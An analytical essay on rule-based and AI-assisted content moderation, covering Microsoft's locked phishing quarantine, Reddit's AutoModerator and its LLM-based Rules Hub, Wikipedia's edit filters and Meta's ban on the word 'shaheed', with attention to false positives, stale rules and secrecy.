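Administrators objected that Microsoft was now overriding their decisions about their own mail. On Microsoft's forum, one argued that "secure by default" should mean a safe initial setting that customers can change, whereas Microsoft's documentation says that nobody can turn this one off. A commenter on the Office 365 for IT Pros article said that clients had dozens of messages stuck in quarantine without warning, and that writing a mail flow rule for every domain was no solution. Within a year, mail flow rules could no longer release such messages.

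Microsoft replied that it was "acting on your behalf" and doing what customers would do if they knew a message was malicious. Saini added that the broad exceptions did more harm than good and that false positives for high-confidence phishing were extremely rare. Microsoft told administrators to submit any message that was wrongly flagged. The Office 365 for IT Pros article largely agreed, reporting very little high-confidence phishing worth releasing, and suggested checking whether the sender's authentication was in order.

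The argument about what customers would do if they knew holds only when the filter's verdict is correct. An administrator expecting a contract from a known supplier may have better evidence than the filter, and Microsoft has published no error rate that would show how often this happens. Microsoft also cites a finding that users are 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the Junk folder than in quarantine. That is a good reason to quarantine dangerous mail, but it doesn't show that the filter has chosen the right messages. The stronger argument for the limit is that a missed phishing message can compromise a whole organisation, while an administrator can still release a message that was wrongly stopped.

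Some customers now pay another company to reverse Microsoft's decisions. Check Point's *Overriding Microsoft High-Confidence Phish False Positives* advertises a product that automatically releases mail from Microsoft's quarantine if Check Point's filter classifies it as clean. Other administrators have complained that Microsoft releases too much quarantined mail. *Quarantine emails marked as High Confidence Phish are being system released* (seckogurudi, 2025) reports that the service released about 20 such messages within moments of quarantining them, and that it would then accept only reports that they appeared clean.

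## Reddit's AutoModerator and its planned replacement

Reddit plans to replace many of the rules its users have written, whereas Microsoft only restricted its customers' exceptions and left the lists in place. Unpaid volunteers moderate Reddit's tens of thousands of discussion communities, called subreddits. They decide what is off-topic, how rude a member may be and what a title must contain. A program called AutoModerator does much of the enforcement by checking new posts and comments against pattern rules that each subreddit's moderators write.

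AutoModerator uses rules rather than a trained model. The rules work alongside Reddit's sitewide spam and abuse filters, so a rule-only hit here is a post that a community's rule stops but Reddit's filters would have let through.

An invented rule for a community about houseplants could look like this:

```
type: submission
title+body: ["for sale", "discount code"]
author:
    account_age: "< 7 days"
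action: filter
action_reason: "Possible selling by a new account"
```

The first line applies the rule to posts, which Reddit calls submissions, but not to comments. A post matches if its title or text contains one of the two phrases and its author's account is less than seven days old. The last line is a note for the moderators' log.

The word after "action" determines what happens to a matching post. With "filter", AutoModerator hides the post and holds it in the moderation queue for a moderator to decide. With "remove", it hides the post without queuing it for review. With "report", it leaves the post up and adds it to the queue. A cautious team can start a new rule on "report" and count how many matches deserved removal before letting the rule hide anything. This is close to log-only mode, except that every match makes work for a moderator.

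Suppose someone who joined yesterday asks, "My garden centre has orchid bark for sale. Is it safe for a young monstera?" The rule holds the question, which is a false positive. It would let a member of two years post the same words. It would also miss a new seller who writes "message me for prices", and the obvious response is to add that phrase to the list.

### How much of the work is automatic

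Moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments between July and December 2025, according to Reddit's account of its transparency report. Automated systems handled 68.6% of these removals, which is more than 55 million, or about 300,000 a day. The 68.6% combines AutoModerator with moderation apps that run on Devvit, Reddit's platform for developers, so it doesn't give AutoModerator's own share.

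Many of the removals had nothing to do with abuse. Reddit's total includes posts that were off-topic or in the wrong format, which pattern rules can recognise well. The 68.6% also measures only how much the rules remove, not how accurately they do it. If 1% of their removals were mistaken, the rules would have taken down over half a million acceptable posts and comments in those six months.

### Who looks after the rules

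*Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019) is the best-known study of AutoModerator. Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 16 moderators, who described rules that made mistakes and teams that relied on the few members who could write rules. Users often could not see why a post had been removed. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but each follows from the way the tool works. Its rules are a kind of code, and many volunteer moderators are not programmers. The rules also keep running after the only member who understands them leaves.

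Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) makes the same point in passing, noting that whoever wrote an old rule may have left the subreddit years ago. AutoModerator keeps a version history, so later moderators can look up who changed what. But in July 2026 Reddit acknowledged that in some communities the history page showed the editor as a deleted user, and it did not list a fix until September, according to the changelogs in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). Until then, moderators in those communities could not find out whom to ask about an old rule.

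The rules can also become redundant as Reddit's sitewide filters improve. By July 2026 Reddit had extended its automatic enforcement against hate and violence to all English text on the site. It reported that enforcement followed detection in under five seconds on average, with over 40% fewer false positives than before. Reddit may now remove most of what a community's ten-year-old list of slurs was written to catch. The posts that only the list catches could then be mostly harmless, such as one that quotes a slur to complain about it.

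Moderators find mistakes mainly in the moderation queue. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators who together moderated 408 subreddits. All but four used the queue, most often to check what AutoModerator and Reddit's filters had hidden. The queue is the only place where moderators can review posts that a rule has held, so someone who moderates by reading the subreddit like an ordinary member will never see a false positive. One of the four who avoided the queue helped run two subreddits with millions of members each. This person advised others to "automate moderation away" and left most of the work to AutoModerator and custom AI systems.

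Those who do check the queue work quickly. One respondent's queue usually held fewer than 150 items and took under ten minutes to clear, or about four seconds an item when the queue was near that size. That may be enough time for an obvious advertisement, but over 84% of respondents said they at least sometimes left the queue to look for more context, such as the surrounding conversation or the author's history. One wanted to see reports from people before AutoModerator's, but could not sort the queue that way. Another complained that the log could contain three entries for the same post, which made it hard to trace what had happened.

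Bajpai and Chandrasekharan wrote to the moderation teams of 1,400 subreddits, and those who chose to answer may not be typical. The survey was also designed to collect a range of practices, not to measure how common each one is. Even so, it points to a problem that careful checking doesn't fix. When a moderator approves a wrongly held post, the post leaves the queue but the rule doesn't change. The same rule can hold a similar post the next day, and a different moderator may approve that one. Unless somebody counts how often the team reverses each rule's decisions, a bad rule just looks like routine work. Jhaver and colleagues had already called for audit tools to help moderators tune their rules.

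Some communities also depend on rules outside AutoModerator, written into bots that a member once made. Reddit is closing the public interface that these bots use. It stopped taking new requests for access on 31 October 2026 and plans to start cutting off unregistered apps on 12 January 2027 and the rest in March. In its October changelog, Reddit invites moderators to get in touch if they don't know who maintains a bot their community relies on. The closure will stop forgotten bots from working whether or not they are still useful, and some communities may learn what a bot did only after it stops.

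### Newcomers and unexplained removals

Account age is a popular condition because spammers often use new accounts. Communities also set a minimum for karma, the score that users earn from other people's votes. Both conditions risk filtering newcomers by mistake, as Bluesky's T-shirt rule does, although a new account will eventually meet the age minimum. One moderator in the survey began each session with the held posts, partly because one might be from a new member who needed help urgently.

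Reddit calls these thresholds "invisible barriers" in an announcement that Social Media Today quotes, and it wants communities to rely on them less as its own detection improves. Scott's *Reddit mods* raises the objection that the barrier turning away a first-time poster also stops a banned user who comes back under a new name. Communities can lower it safely only if they have another way to tell the two apart.

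Bajpai and Chandrasekharan ran into this problem themselves. They opened a new account to invite moderators to the survey, and Reddit's spam filter soon hid its messages because it was sending so many. They continued from a personal account that was more than two years old, which a spammer could also have done.

Users still get little explanation when a rule removes their post. In October 2026 Reddit began testing automatic notices that tell users when a moderator has removed their post by hand. The notices don't include a reason, and the test excludes AutoModerator's removals. Reddit has done more to warn people before they post. Its Post Guidance tool warns people while they are writing, and since March 2026 it has also checked links against the community's rules, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. The newcomer with the orchid bark could then reword the question, but a spammer could use the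 same warning to learn which words to avoid.

### Testing a rule before it goes live

Moderators usually find out what a new AutoModerator rule does only when it starts to act on live posts. *ModSandbox* (2023) presents an experimental tool that first runs the rule over a community's past posts. The tool lists the posts the rule would have stopped, flags likely false positives and likely misses, and marks which part of the rule is responsible. Its developers tried it with 10 moderators and reported that it helped them find likely errors quickly and revise their rules to avoid them. For the houseplant rule, a moderator would see the garden-centre question among the matches and could replace "for sale" with a narrower phrase. The trial shows that moderators can use such a tool, but it was too small to show how many errors the tool would prevent over months of real use.

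Past posts, like SpamAssassin's sorted mail, can't include what people will write next year. A test of the age condition also has to use the account's age on the day of the post. Someone who posted on their second day last spring now has an account many months old, so a test using today's age would find almost no matches. Wikipedia's editors avoid both problems by letting a new filter record its matches on live edits before it acts on any.

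### Rules Hub

In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses large language models to assess whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a community's written rule. The houseplant community would replace its list of phrases by switching on enforcement of its rule "No selling". The model should then classify "message me for prices" as selling and the question about orchid bark as harmless.

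In the announcement that Social Media Today quotes, Reddit says moderators will choose which rules to enforce automatically and whether to send a post that breaks one to the queue, filter it or remove it. Moderators can also preview a rule before they switch it on, and read logs afterwards to see why it was applied.

Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities. In August it opened the tool to communities less than 30 days old, and in September to communities with no AutoModerator rules and to moderators who had signed up for early access. According to Android Authority, the company says Rules Hub is not yet ready to replace the existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

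This order of release limits the damage a mistake can do, but Reddit can also learn less from it. A month-old community has few posts, no long-standing customs and no old rules for the new tool to conflict with. Good results there would be weak evidence that the tool would work in a subreddit with a million members and ten years of exceptions.

Rules Hub, the guidance tools and Reddit's own safety filters are due to replace AutoModerator's enforcement, but its other functions will stay. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) also reports Reddit's promise not to change any existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements and proved them in partnership with moderators. As reported, the promise includes no date and no error rate that would count as proof, so much depends on how much say moderators get in deciding whether the replacements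 are ready.

Some moderators are sceptical. On r/modnews, the subreddit where Reddit announces changes to moderators, one wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only 2 of their community's 8 rules. Another asked Reddit to stop fixing things that were not broken. Scott, who quotes the first comment, adds that Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, though migration remained the goal. A few comments don't show what most moderators think, and the count of 2 in 8 is for a single subreddit in August, before Reddit extended the tool's coverage in September. But the vice-president's answer supports the view that a community that gave up AutoModerator at that stage could have lost most of its automatic enforcement.

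### How accurate such a system can be

Reddit's changelogs for August and September describe wider access to Rules Hub and better coverage, but they give no error rates, so they don't show how often it judges rules correctly.

*LLM-Mod* (2024), an early experiment, shows why these matter. It tested a language model on posts from several subreddits, and the model caught 43.1% of the violations and passed 92.3% of the acceptable posts. If 100 posts in 1,000 break a rule, such a model stops 43 of them, but it also stops about 69 of the 900 good ones, so only 38% of the posts it stops break a rule. Models have improved greatly since then, and these figures are no guide to what Rules Hub can do. But because most posts break no rule, a model with a small error rate on good posts can still stop more good posts than bad ones, even if it catches most violations.

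A better model will not remove every error, because moderators themselves disagree. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million moderation log entries covering five years and 24 subreddits. Moderators disagreed about one case in seven, and almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. Even state-of-the-art language models struggled with the disputed cases. Alipour and colleagues used measures from information theory to show that these cases are inherently harder to decide than undisputed ones, and concluded that expert human moderators have to oversee moderation.

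The true rate of disagreement may be higher than one in seven, since a log records a dispute only if a second person looked at the case. For Rules Hub, the choice of action therefore matters more than the choice of model. A community can reasonably let the tool remove posts under a rule that its moderators apply almost unanimously, such as a ban on advertising. If moderators often reverse one another over "Be civil", the tool should send posts flagged under that rule to the queue.

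### Whether intent goes stale

Keyword rules go stale when people change their wording, as seems to have happened to SpamAssassin's tests for misspellings, so moderators have to keep adding to AutoModerator's lists. A language model can recognise a sales pitch even when none of its words are on a list, so Rules Hub should end most of this work. It also helps volunteers who can't write patterns, because they can read and correct a plain-English rule themselves.

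But the written rule never fully described what moderators do. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) extracted the criteria that Reddit communities apply in practice and found that they enforced seemingly shared norms quite differently. Some of the patterns, such as how much strong language a community tolerates, were not written in any document. Suppose the houseplant moderators have always allowed members to give away cuttings and ask recipients to pay the postage. Their AutoModerator rule never interfered, because such posts don't contain "for sale". A model that applies "No selling" might stop these posts, and the moderators would then have to write an exception they had never needed before.

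The written rule can also go out of date. If the moderators later allow a monthly sales thread and announce it in a post, but leave the rule as it was, the model may go on enforcing the old policy. Human moderators would have remembered the change. A team using Rules Hub has to keep the wording of its rules up to date, just as it had to update its patterns in AutoModerator. Members also read these rules, and a short one such as "No low-effort posts" may work well as advice to them but give a model very little guidance.

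Reddit can also change the model. An AutoModerator rule gives the same answer for the same post and author details until somebody edits it. In September 2026 Reddit improved the model behind Rules Hub so that it could enforce rules it previously couldn't. Reddit said that some rules that had been off might now be switched on, and promised to contact the affected communities first. The changelog includes no such promise for rules that are already on, although a new model may judge these differently too, so moderators could see decisions change under a rule that nobody had edited. Spotify's team similarly found that new punctuation in a policy could alter a model's verdicts.

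Moderators would see only part of such a shift in the logs. The logs record why a rule acted, so a moderator can find a new kind of false positive there. But when the model stops recognising a post as a violation, no rule acts on it, so the logs don't show the miss. The team would learn of it only if a member reported the post or a moderator happened to read it.

Previews could help, depending on what they contain. According to Reddit's changelog, moderators can try a rule on sample content, while Android Authority reports that they can try it on older posts. Generic samples would show whether the model applies "No selling" correctly in general, but it would take the community's own posts, including those restored after a mistake, to show whether the model applies "selling" as that community means it. Moderators could save a few dozen such posts, such as an offer of free cuttings for postage,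 with their final decisions and rerun them whenever Reddit changes the model or somebody edits the rule.

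## Wikipedia's edit filters

Wikipedia's volunteers write pattern rules much like those in Reddit's AutoModerator, but one set of filters covers the whole English encyclopedia, and the community has agreed on how to test and review them. An edit filter checks an edit before Wikipedia saves it, and can also check page moves, file uploads and new accounts. *You Shall Not Publish* (Vaseva and Müller-Birn, 2020) gives the example of filter 50, "Shouting", which matches text in capitals from users whose accounts are not yet established. If such a user types random capitals at the top of the article on sea otters, a warning appears before the edit goes live. The 2020 version of the pattern would also have produced a false positive for a newcomer whose only change was to add the line "UNESCO, UNICEF".

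The software logs every edit that matches a filter. The filter can also tag the edit for others to check, warn the user but still let them save it, or disallow it. Wikipedia's *Edit filter/Documentation* lists one further penalty, which is removing or delaying the "autoconfirmed" status that new accounts otherwise gain automatically. The software can block accounts too, but English Wikipedia leaves this feature off. Many editors were uncomfortable with a program that could block people indefinitely.

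A warning alone can stop many edits. According to Aude's *Abuse Filter is enabled*, in the first five days after the filters' launch in March 2009, 1,926 new or unregistered users were warned when they tried to blank a page, and 72% of them did not go ahead. The figure doesn't show how many of them were vandals. A reader pointed out that some people blank an article because it libels them and they don't know what else to do.

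Filters act before any of Wikipedia's trained models. Once Wikipedia has saved an edit, ClueBot NG, a bot with a trained classifier, may undo it within seconds. At the time of the study, a second system called ORES scored saved edits so that volunteers could check the most suspicious ones, and people found other vandalism by reading the articles. An edit that a filter disallows is never saved, so it doesn't reach these checks. The filter log records the edits that were stopped, but not how many of them ClueBot NG would have undone. To find the edits that a filter stopped and the classifier would have missed, somebody would have to run the classifier on the logged attempts.

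In *You shall not publish*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Vaseva (2019) asked why Wikipedia introduced filters when it already had bots. One reason was obvious but persistent vandalism, such as moving many pages to nonsense titles, which took volunteers a long time to clean up. Editors were also unhappy with some bots, whose operators didn't answer complaints or had barely tested their code. Vaseva and Müller-Birn suggest that filters have survived alongside better models because they are easier to change. Adapting a model to a new kind of attack takes training data and time, while one person who can write search patterns can adapt a filter.

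Few people are allowed to create or change edit filters. English Wikipedia had 154 "edit filter managers" in May 2019, some of them inactive, compared with 1,181 administrators that March. Administrators can give themselves the manager's role. Anyone can use a public page to request a filter.

### Nearly a thousand filters in ten years

Vaseva and Müller-Birn downloaded the list of filters on 6 January 2019. Deleting a filter only marks it as deleted, so the list contained every filter that anyone had made on English Wikipedia:

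| State | Public | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 110 | 91 | 201 |
| Disabled | 35 | 118 | 153 |
| Deleted | 216 | 384 | 600 |
| Total | 361 | 593 | 954 |

Managers had retired almost four in five filters, and the number of active ones had stayed roughly stable over the years. Most of the other rule sets described so far only grew.

The researchers also classified the filters by purpose, with 713 aimed at vandalism and 157 at good-faith mistakes, such as adding text without sources. Most of the rest were for maintenance, such as tracking a software bug. About 19% of the vandalism filters were still active, compared with 35% of the good-faith ones. Vaseva and Müller-Birn explain that newcomers make the same mistakes every year, while a type of vandalism comes and goes, and managers switch off its filter once it stops. But they couldn't read the patterns of hidden filters and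 assumed that all of these targeted vandalism, so the comparison is partly between hidden and public filters.

Filters for good-faith mistakes produced a larger share of matches in the early years than later, when most matches came from vandalism filters. Matches jumped to 372,907 in January 2016 and stayed above their earlier level, and the researchers couldn't establish why. About 72,000 of that month's matches were attempts to create accounts, most of them logged by one hidden filter that took no action. A rise in matches can therefore reflect what filter managers choose to log as well as the amount of vandalism.

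Wikipedia's edit filter noticeboard listed 324 active filters in April 2024, 61% more than in January 2019. By then, the numbers assigned to new filters had passed 1,300.

### How the community tests and reviews filters

Under the community's guidelines, a new filter starts in log-only mode. Managers read its matches until they can judge whether the problem is real and frequent enough to need a filter, and only then consider setting it to tag edits, warn editors or disallow edits. They should disallow only edits that "substantially all good-faith editors would agree are undesirable", or those covered by a specific community agreement. They may make a filter stricter during a wave of vandalism, then relax it once it rarely matches.

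The guidelines also discourage filters for trivial errors or for trouble on a single page, because every filter runs on every edit. Users can report false positives on a dedicated page, and managers discuss changes on a public noticeboard.

Early mistakes showed why testing was necessary. Aude reports that soon after the launch, administrators' errors produced a filter that matched every edit and took autoconfirmed status from 200 users before somebody switched it off. The software could undo this in bulk. According to a developer on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's programmers track faults and requests, the software also automatically disables a filter's more dangerous actions if someone changed the filter in the past day and it matches at least 5% of recent edits. This wouldn't stop a rule that goes stale, such as SpamAssassin's date rule, which nobody had edited on the day it began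 to match nearly everything.

Each filter has a change history, which anyone can read if the filter is public. For hidden filters, the public log still shows who made each change and when. According to *Increased visibility in wiki-replicas for volunteers fighting vandals* on Phabricator, Wikimedia's security staff have recommended restricting this information because it can expose volunteers to harassment. One editor objected that harassers would target the people who block them, whose names are public anyway. Another replied that persistent vandals use any source they can find. Removing the names would protect volunteers, but other editors could no longer see whom to ask about a filter.

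### A shared limit on computation

The software checks each edit against the active filters before saving it, so more filters mean a longer wait. To limit the delay, Wikipedia caps the number of "conditions" that all filters together may use on one edit. A condition is roughly one comparison, such as whether the user's account is established. Vaseva and Müller-Birn credit this cap with keeping the number of active filters stable. When the filters are near the cap, a manager who wants to add one has to retire an old filter or rewrite it to use fewer conditions.

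If an edit reaches the cap, the software skips the remaining filters. Developers on Wikimedia Phabricator had the software tag these edits because they had escaped some checks and because the tags help managers find filters that use a lot of computation.

A filter that never matches still uses some of the budget, because the software tests its conditions until one fails. Filter 50 uses little of the budget when an experienced editor makes an edit, because its first condition, that the account is not established, fails.

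The cap on conditions limits processing time only crudely. A developer explained on Wikimedia Phabricator that a thousand simple comparisons can run much faster than one badly written search pattern, which counts as a single condition. A time limit would be better, but the software can't easily interrupt a slow search.

The cap was also an old setting that people had kept without checking its basis. English Wikipedia's cap was 1,000 in 2017, and *Measure AbuseFilter runtime*, another Phabricator discussion, noted that it was years old and that raising it might do little or no harm. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia Commons, the shared image library, had already received a higher cap of 2,000 in June 2016, after a contributor argued that its small community needed more filters than other wikis. Developers later gave every wiki the same cap, partly because several large wikis kept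 reaching the old one.

In April 2024 English Wikipedia's filters used about 996 conditions, nearly all of the old limit but only half of the new one. The growth in active filters fits Vaseva and Müller-Birn's explanation, since managers have less reason to retire filters when they have room for more. More vandalism could also have caused the growth. Either way, the limit forces managers to weigh old filters against new ones only when they are close to reaching it.

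Managers also look for filters that have stopped matching. The noticeboard's count in April 2024 included 47 "stale" filters, meaning filters with no matches in the past 30 days. A rule that is stale in this report's sense may still match very often, as the date rule did in 2010. The statistics on each filter's page are little help, because the software reset them every 10,000 actions, according to a complaint on Wikimedia Phabricator.

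In 2016 an editor filed the request *Automatically disable rarely used Edit Filters* on Phabricator, where it remains at the lowest priority. Other editors objected that many filters target a persistent vandal who may return after a long absence, so a lack of matches doesn't mean a filter has failed. Microsoft's customers have the same problem, since an exception for a quarterly supplier can expire between invoices. One editor proposed letting each filter's author choose whether it expires and after how many days. Another wanted only a list of inactive filters for people to check.

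### The dispute over hidden filters

The original plan was to hide every filter from the public, but the community rejected it. The guideline now allows hiding a filter only where necessary, mainly to keep determined vandals from studying its pattern. Anyone who reads filter 50, for example, can get past it by putting a space after every fourth capital letter.

Managers have not always followed the guideline. Vaseva and Müller-Birn found that managers had hidden some filters for general vandalism, although they usually published these later. Hidden active filters most often disallow edits, so outsiders know little about many of the filters whose mistakes matter most. Managers often publish a hidden filter when they delete it, but 384 deleted filters were still hidden in January 2019.

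*Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 9* (2021) records a September 2021 discussion in which an editor called Taking Out The Trash listed nine hidden filters whose titles suggested they targeted ordinary vandalism. One manager gave good reasons for hiding two of them. The first catches users who paste in an e-mail address by accident, and publishing its log would expose the addresses. The second often matches when somebody is repeatedly testing a hidden filter, so its log would reveal those attempts. But the manager didn't know why filter 34 was hidden. Another editor replied that it and several others on the list had been written against particular vandals who knew how filters worked.

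Taking Out The Trash then asked whether those vandals were still active or the filters had gradually become general ones. The reply was that the filters still targeted current vandals, among others, but that some would be good candidates for review. Any editor could have checked this in the history of a public filter, but here the questioner had to rely on the answer.

Secrecy also leaves false positives uncorrected. Filters sometimes stop new users from adding a song whose title contains a swear word. The editor Taking Out The Trash, who seemed to be one of only two people regularly answering reports of false positives, couldn't judge those that involved only hidden filters. Few filter managers were available to handle these, and many reports were archived without a reply.

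Hiding some filters has made the public ones harder to study. In 2024 Wikimedia staff discovered that a public copy of the database exposed the logs of hidden filters, as *Public wiki replicas contain abuse filter logs for filters that are private* on Phabricator describes. They removed the whole log table from the copy, including the entries for public filters. This broke a tool that many editors used to analyse filters and removed the data a bot used to report inactive ones. Its author has since asked for a replacement within Wikipedia's own software.

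### Read-only access for trusted editors

In 2017 the community created a compromise role, the "edit filter helper", who can read hidden filters and their logs but can't change them. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about four to one, according to *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 3* (2017). They argued that people who track vandals across many accounts need to see why a filter matched, and that read-only access prevents accidental changes. Opponents replied that a vandal could defeat a filter just by reading its pattern, and that someone could do useful work for a while only to gain access.

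The edit filter helper role has remained rare. According to Wikipedia's policy on the role, it had 23 holders in May 2024 and is "routinely denied even to experienced editors". Most applicants have to show a need for access and go through at least seven days of public discussion. The editor Taking Out The Trash applied in 2021 so they could answer false positive reports. Several editors accepted that the applicant was competent but opposed the request because the account was little more than a month old. Misuse of read-only access is almost impossible to detect, which gave them a reason for caution, but someone still needed to answer the reports.

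Another editor suggested letting more people see the logs but not the patterns. Taking Out The Trash thought this would be useless, because a reader who doesn't know what the filter was meant to catch can't tell whether a match is a mistake. That is true of some matches, but a reader can see that a correct song title is harmless without knowing the pattern. Access to the logs could help with such cases while keeping the patterns secret.

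Every administrator can read the hidden filters, but too few do. During the 2017 debate, the editor who proposed the helper role said that most administrators didn't know they had access. Helpers can't raise problems freely, because they may lose the helper right if they share details with unauthorised people. Users are asked on the noticeboard to email a manager about concerns with hidden filters, so other editors can't tell whether anyone has acted on those concerns.

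Vaseva and Müller-Birn left open whether filters guide newcomers or drive them away. Most researchers study Wikipedia through the saved versions of its articles, where a disallowed edit leaves no trace. The filter's log records the attempt, but few people can read that log if the filter is hidden.

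## Meta's banned word, blocked hashtag and wrongly stored cartoon

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also keeps some of its lists secret, and no outside volunteers can read them. Much of what the public knows about them comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its advice on policy does not.

### A word that always counted as praise

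Meta keeps a list of "designated" people and organisations that it considers dangerous, including terrorists, hate groups and criminal gangs. The list covers everyone on certain US government lists, and Meta adds others. Until December 2023, Meta banned praise of anyone in the most dangerous tier. Its instructions to moderators counted the Arabic word "shaheed" as praise whenever it referred to such a person. Users could normally mention designated people to report on them, condemn them or discuss them neutrally, but Meta did not apply these exceptions to "shaheed", so the word used this way broke the rules whatever else the post contained.

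The usual English translation of "shaheed" is "martyr", and Meta based the rule on that meaning. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* describes several others. The word can mean bearing witness, and it is also a first name and, in some regions, a surname. People use it for those who die serving their country or performing a religious duty, and for victims of natural disasters and terrorist attacks. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the victims of the Christchurch shooting. Terrorist organisations do use the word to glorify killers, but the rule also covered a large amount of ordinary speech.

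Many languages have borrowed the word from Arabic, so the rule had effects far beyond the Arab world. In its request for the Board's advice, Meta (2023) estimated that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The estimate came from the impressions of policy experts and reviewers, not from a count. However, Meta had analysed content it reviewed between November 2021 and January 2022, and found that the word was the largest single category of removals under its policy on dangerous organisations.

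Some of the mistakes came from applying the rule exactly as Meta wrote it. In one of the Oversight Board's examples, Meta would have removed a resident's complaint about the condition of a local road because the road was named after a designated person and its name included "shaheed". In another, a government press release announcing a designated person's death uses the word as a customary title. According to Meta, news outlets could quote somebody else who used the word but could not use it themselves, even where custom required it.

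The rule also made wrongful removals more likely for posts about people it was never meant to cover. Suppose someone mourning a relative killed in a terrorist attack called them "shaheed" and condemned the attackers by name. The rule allowed the post because the relative was not on Meta's list. But the post contained both the word and a designated name, and a reviewer or classifier that usually treated that combination as a violation could easily remove it.

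As often happens with word lists, the errors mainly affected certain groups, here speakers of Arabic and of languages that had borrowed the word, many of them Muslims. Each removal also brought a "severe strike", which led to account restrictions sooner than an ordinary strike. Facebook pages reached the limits faster than personal accounts, so news organisations were at particular risk. In 2024 the Oversight Board said that the rule had censored millions of people, but didn't explain how it arrived at that number.

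Meta could not tell from its accuracy checks how badly the rule was performing. The company told the Board that it measured accuracy across its whole policy on dangerous organisations, not for each type of violation. A rule for one word could therefore have a high error rate while the overall figure looked acceptable. According to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, Meta has since begun to measure different types of violation separately, but it does not expect to publish the results by language or region.

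### Four years from review to repair

Meta began reviewing the rule in the spring of 2020. It consulted 44 outside experts and organisations, who told it that the word's meaning depended on who used it and whom they meant. The review produced two alternatives, but the company couldn't agree on either and left the ban in place. In February 2023 it asked the Board what to do.

The Board was finishing its answer when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It delayed publication to check whether its advice would hold up in the crisis, and commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any designated person or group. However, the researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, so the study shows that the word has many harmless uses but not what share of the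 removed posts praised terrorists. eBay's fraud detector had a similar gap in its data, because earlier rules had already removed some transactions.

Meta defended the ban mainly on grounds of scale. Thousands of decisions have to be consistent, which is easiest with a rule that requires no judgement about context. Even a careful person often cannot tell from a single post what its author meant. Meta expected exceptions to require more training for reviewers and classifiers, and thought they could lead to more mistakes. It also argued that the ban made users safer, although it had no concrete data connecting the word to violence.

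In March 2024 the Oversight Board advised Meta to end the ban on the word. It accepted that moderation on this scale needs some clear-cut rules and that any system will make mistakes, but it objected that this ban removed harmless posts even when reviewers applied it perfectly. Without the ban, Meta would still prohibit glorification, support for terrorist groups and incitement, which cover the most dangerous posts. I find the Board's argument stronger, because Meta showed that the ban took little effort to apply but not that it removed the right posts.

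A minority of the Board disagreed. Some members thought terrorist groups' use of the word for recruitment was reason enough to keep the ban. Others noted that nobody had good data on the harm the word caused or on the number of wrongful removals, and preferred to keep the ban as a precaution.

Opponents of a looser rule also pointed to praise that Meta had missed. *Policy Advisory Opinion 2023-01* (Cohen Montemayor, 2023) reported on 300 Facebook posts that the monitoring group CyberWell had identified as probably antisemitic. Some combined "shaheed" with praise for designated people and were still online despite the ban. These posts are evidence of weak enforcement, but Meta could remove posts that openly glorify violence without banning the word.

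### The test that replaced the ban

The Board recommended removing a post that calls a designated person "shaheed" only if it breaks another rule or contains at least one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon;
- a statement that the author intends to use or carry a weapon, or that others should;
- a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack.

Even then, the post can stay up if it reports on the person, condemns them or discusses them neutrally. The complaint about the road would stay up because it contains none of the signals. A newspaper report of a militant's death might include a photograph of him with a rifle, so a reviewer would have to decide whether the post was news. The new test therefore brings back some of the judgement Meta had wanted to avoid, but only for posts with a signal or another possible violation.

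Meta had proposed six signals, but the Board considered two of them, military language and references to looting, too broad. Before accepting the new test on 2 July 2024, Meta had staff label real posts from the countries where the word was common. Meta reported that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, but it gave no figures.

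According to its report on the second half of 2024, Meta had revised its instructions to moderators by October but had not yet updated the public rules, which it expected to do in 2025. Even before that revision, in December 2023, Meta had deleted the public example that called a terrorist a "martyr" ("shaheed" in the Arabic version), while moderators continued to enforce the ban. Users at that time could not have learned from the public rules that the word was forbidden.

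The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the blanket ban as effectively over. SMEX, a digital rights group, welcomed the Board's advice but called Meta's response inadequate, partly because Meta still refuses to publish its lists of designated people and completely banned terms.

Each name on the list of designated people also extends the rules to more posts. In 2022 Meta designated fewer than 1,000 entities and used its process for removing old ones fewer than 10 times. The Board asked for regular audits. Meta has since set out criteria for removal, under which anyone still on the relevant US lists can't be removed, and now considers the recommendation complete. Its update links to a public page about how the company assesses designations, but does not report how many names an audit has removed.

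### The hashtag that named a mosque

A US government list also led Instagram and Facebook to block the hashtag #AlAqsa in May 2021. Israeli police entered Jerusalem's Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, during prayers on 7 May, as protests over the eviction of Palestinian families were turning into a wider conflict. People used the hashtag to follow and discuss events there, but users who searched for it could no longer find the posts.

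BSR, a consultancy that Meta hired to examine its conduct during the conflict, traced the block to one of Meta's outsourced workers. The worker was taking terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The hashtag contained only the part of the group's name that it shared with the mosque. Anyone who had looked at a few dozen recent posts with the hashtag would have seen the mistake, and running the new entry in log-only mode would have collected those posts automatically.

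Users reported the block on 11 May, and Meta published an explanation the next day. People noticed the mistake quickly because many were searching for the same well-known name during a major news event. The same mistake with a village mosque's name might have lasted much longer.

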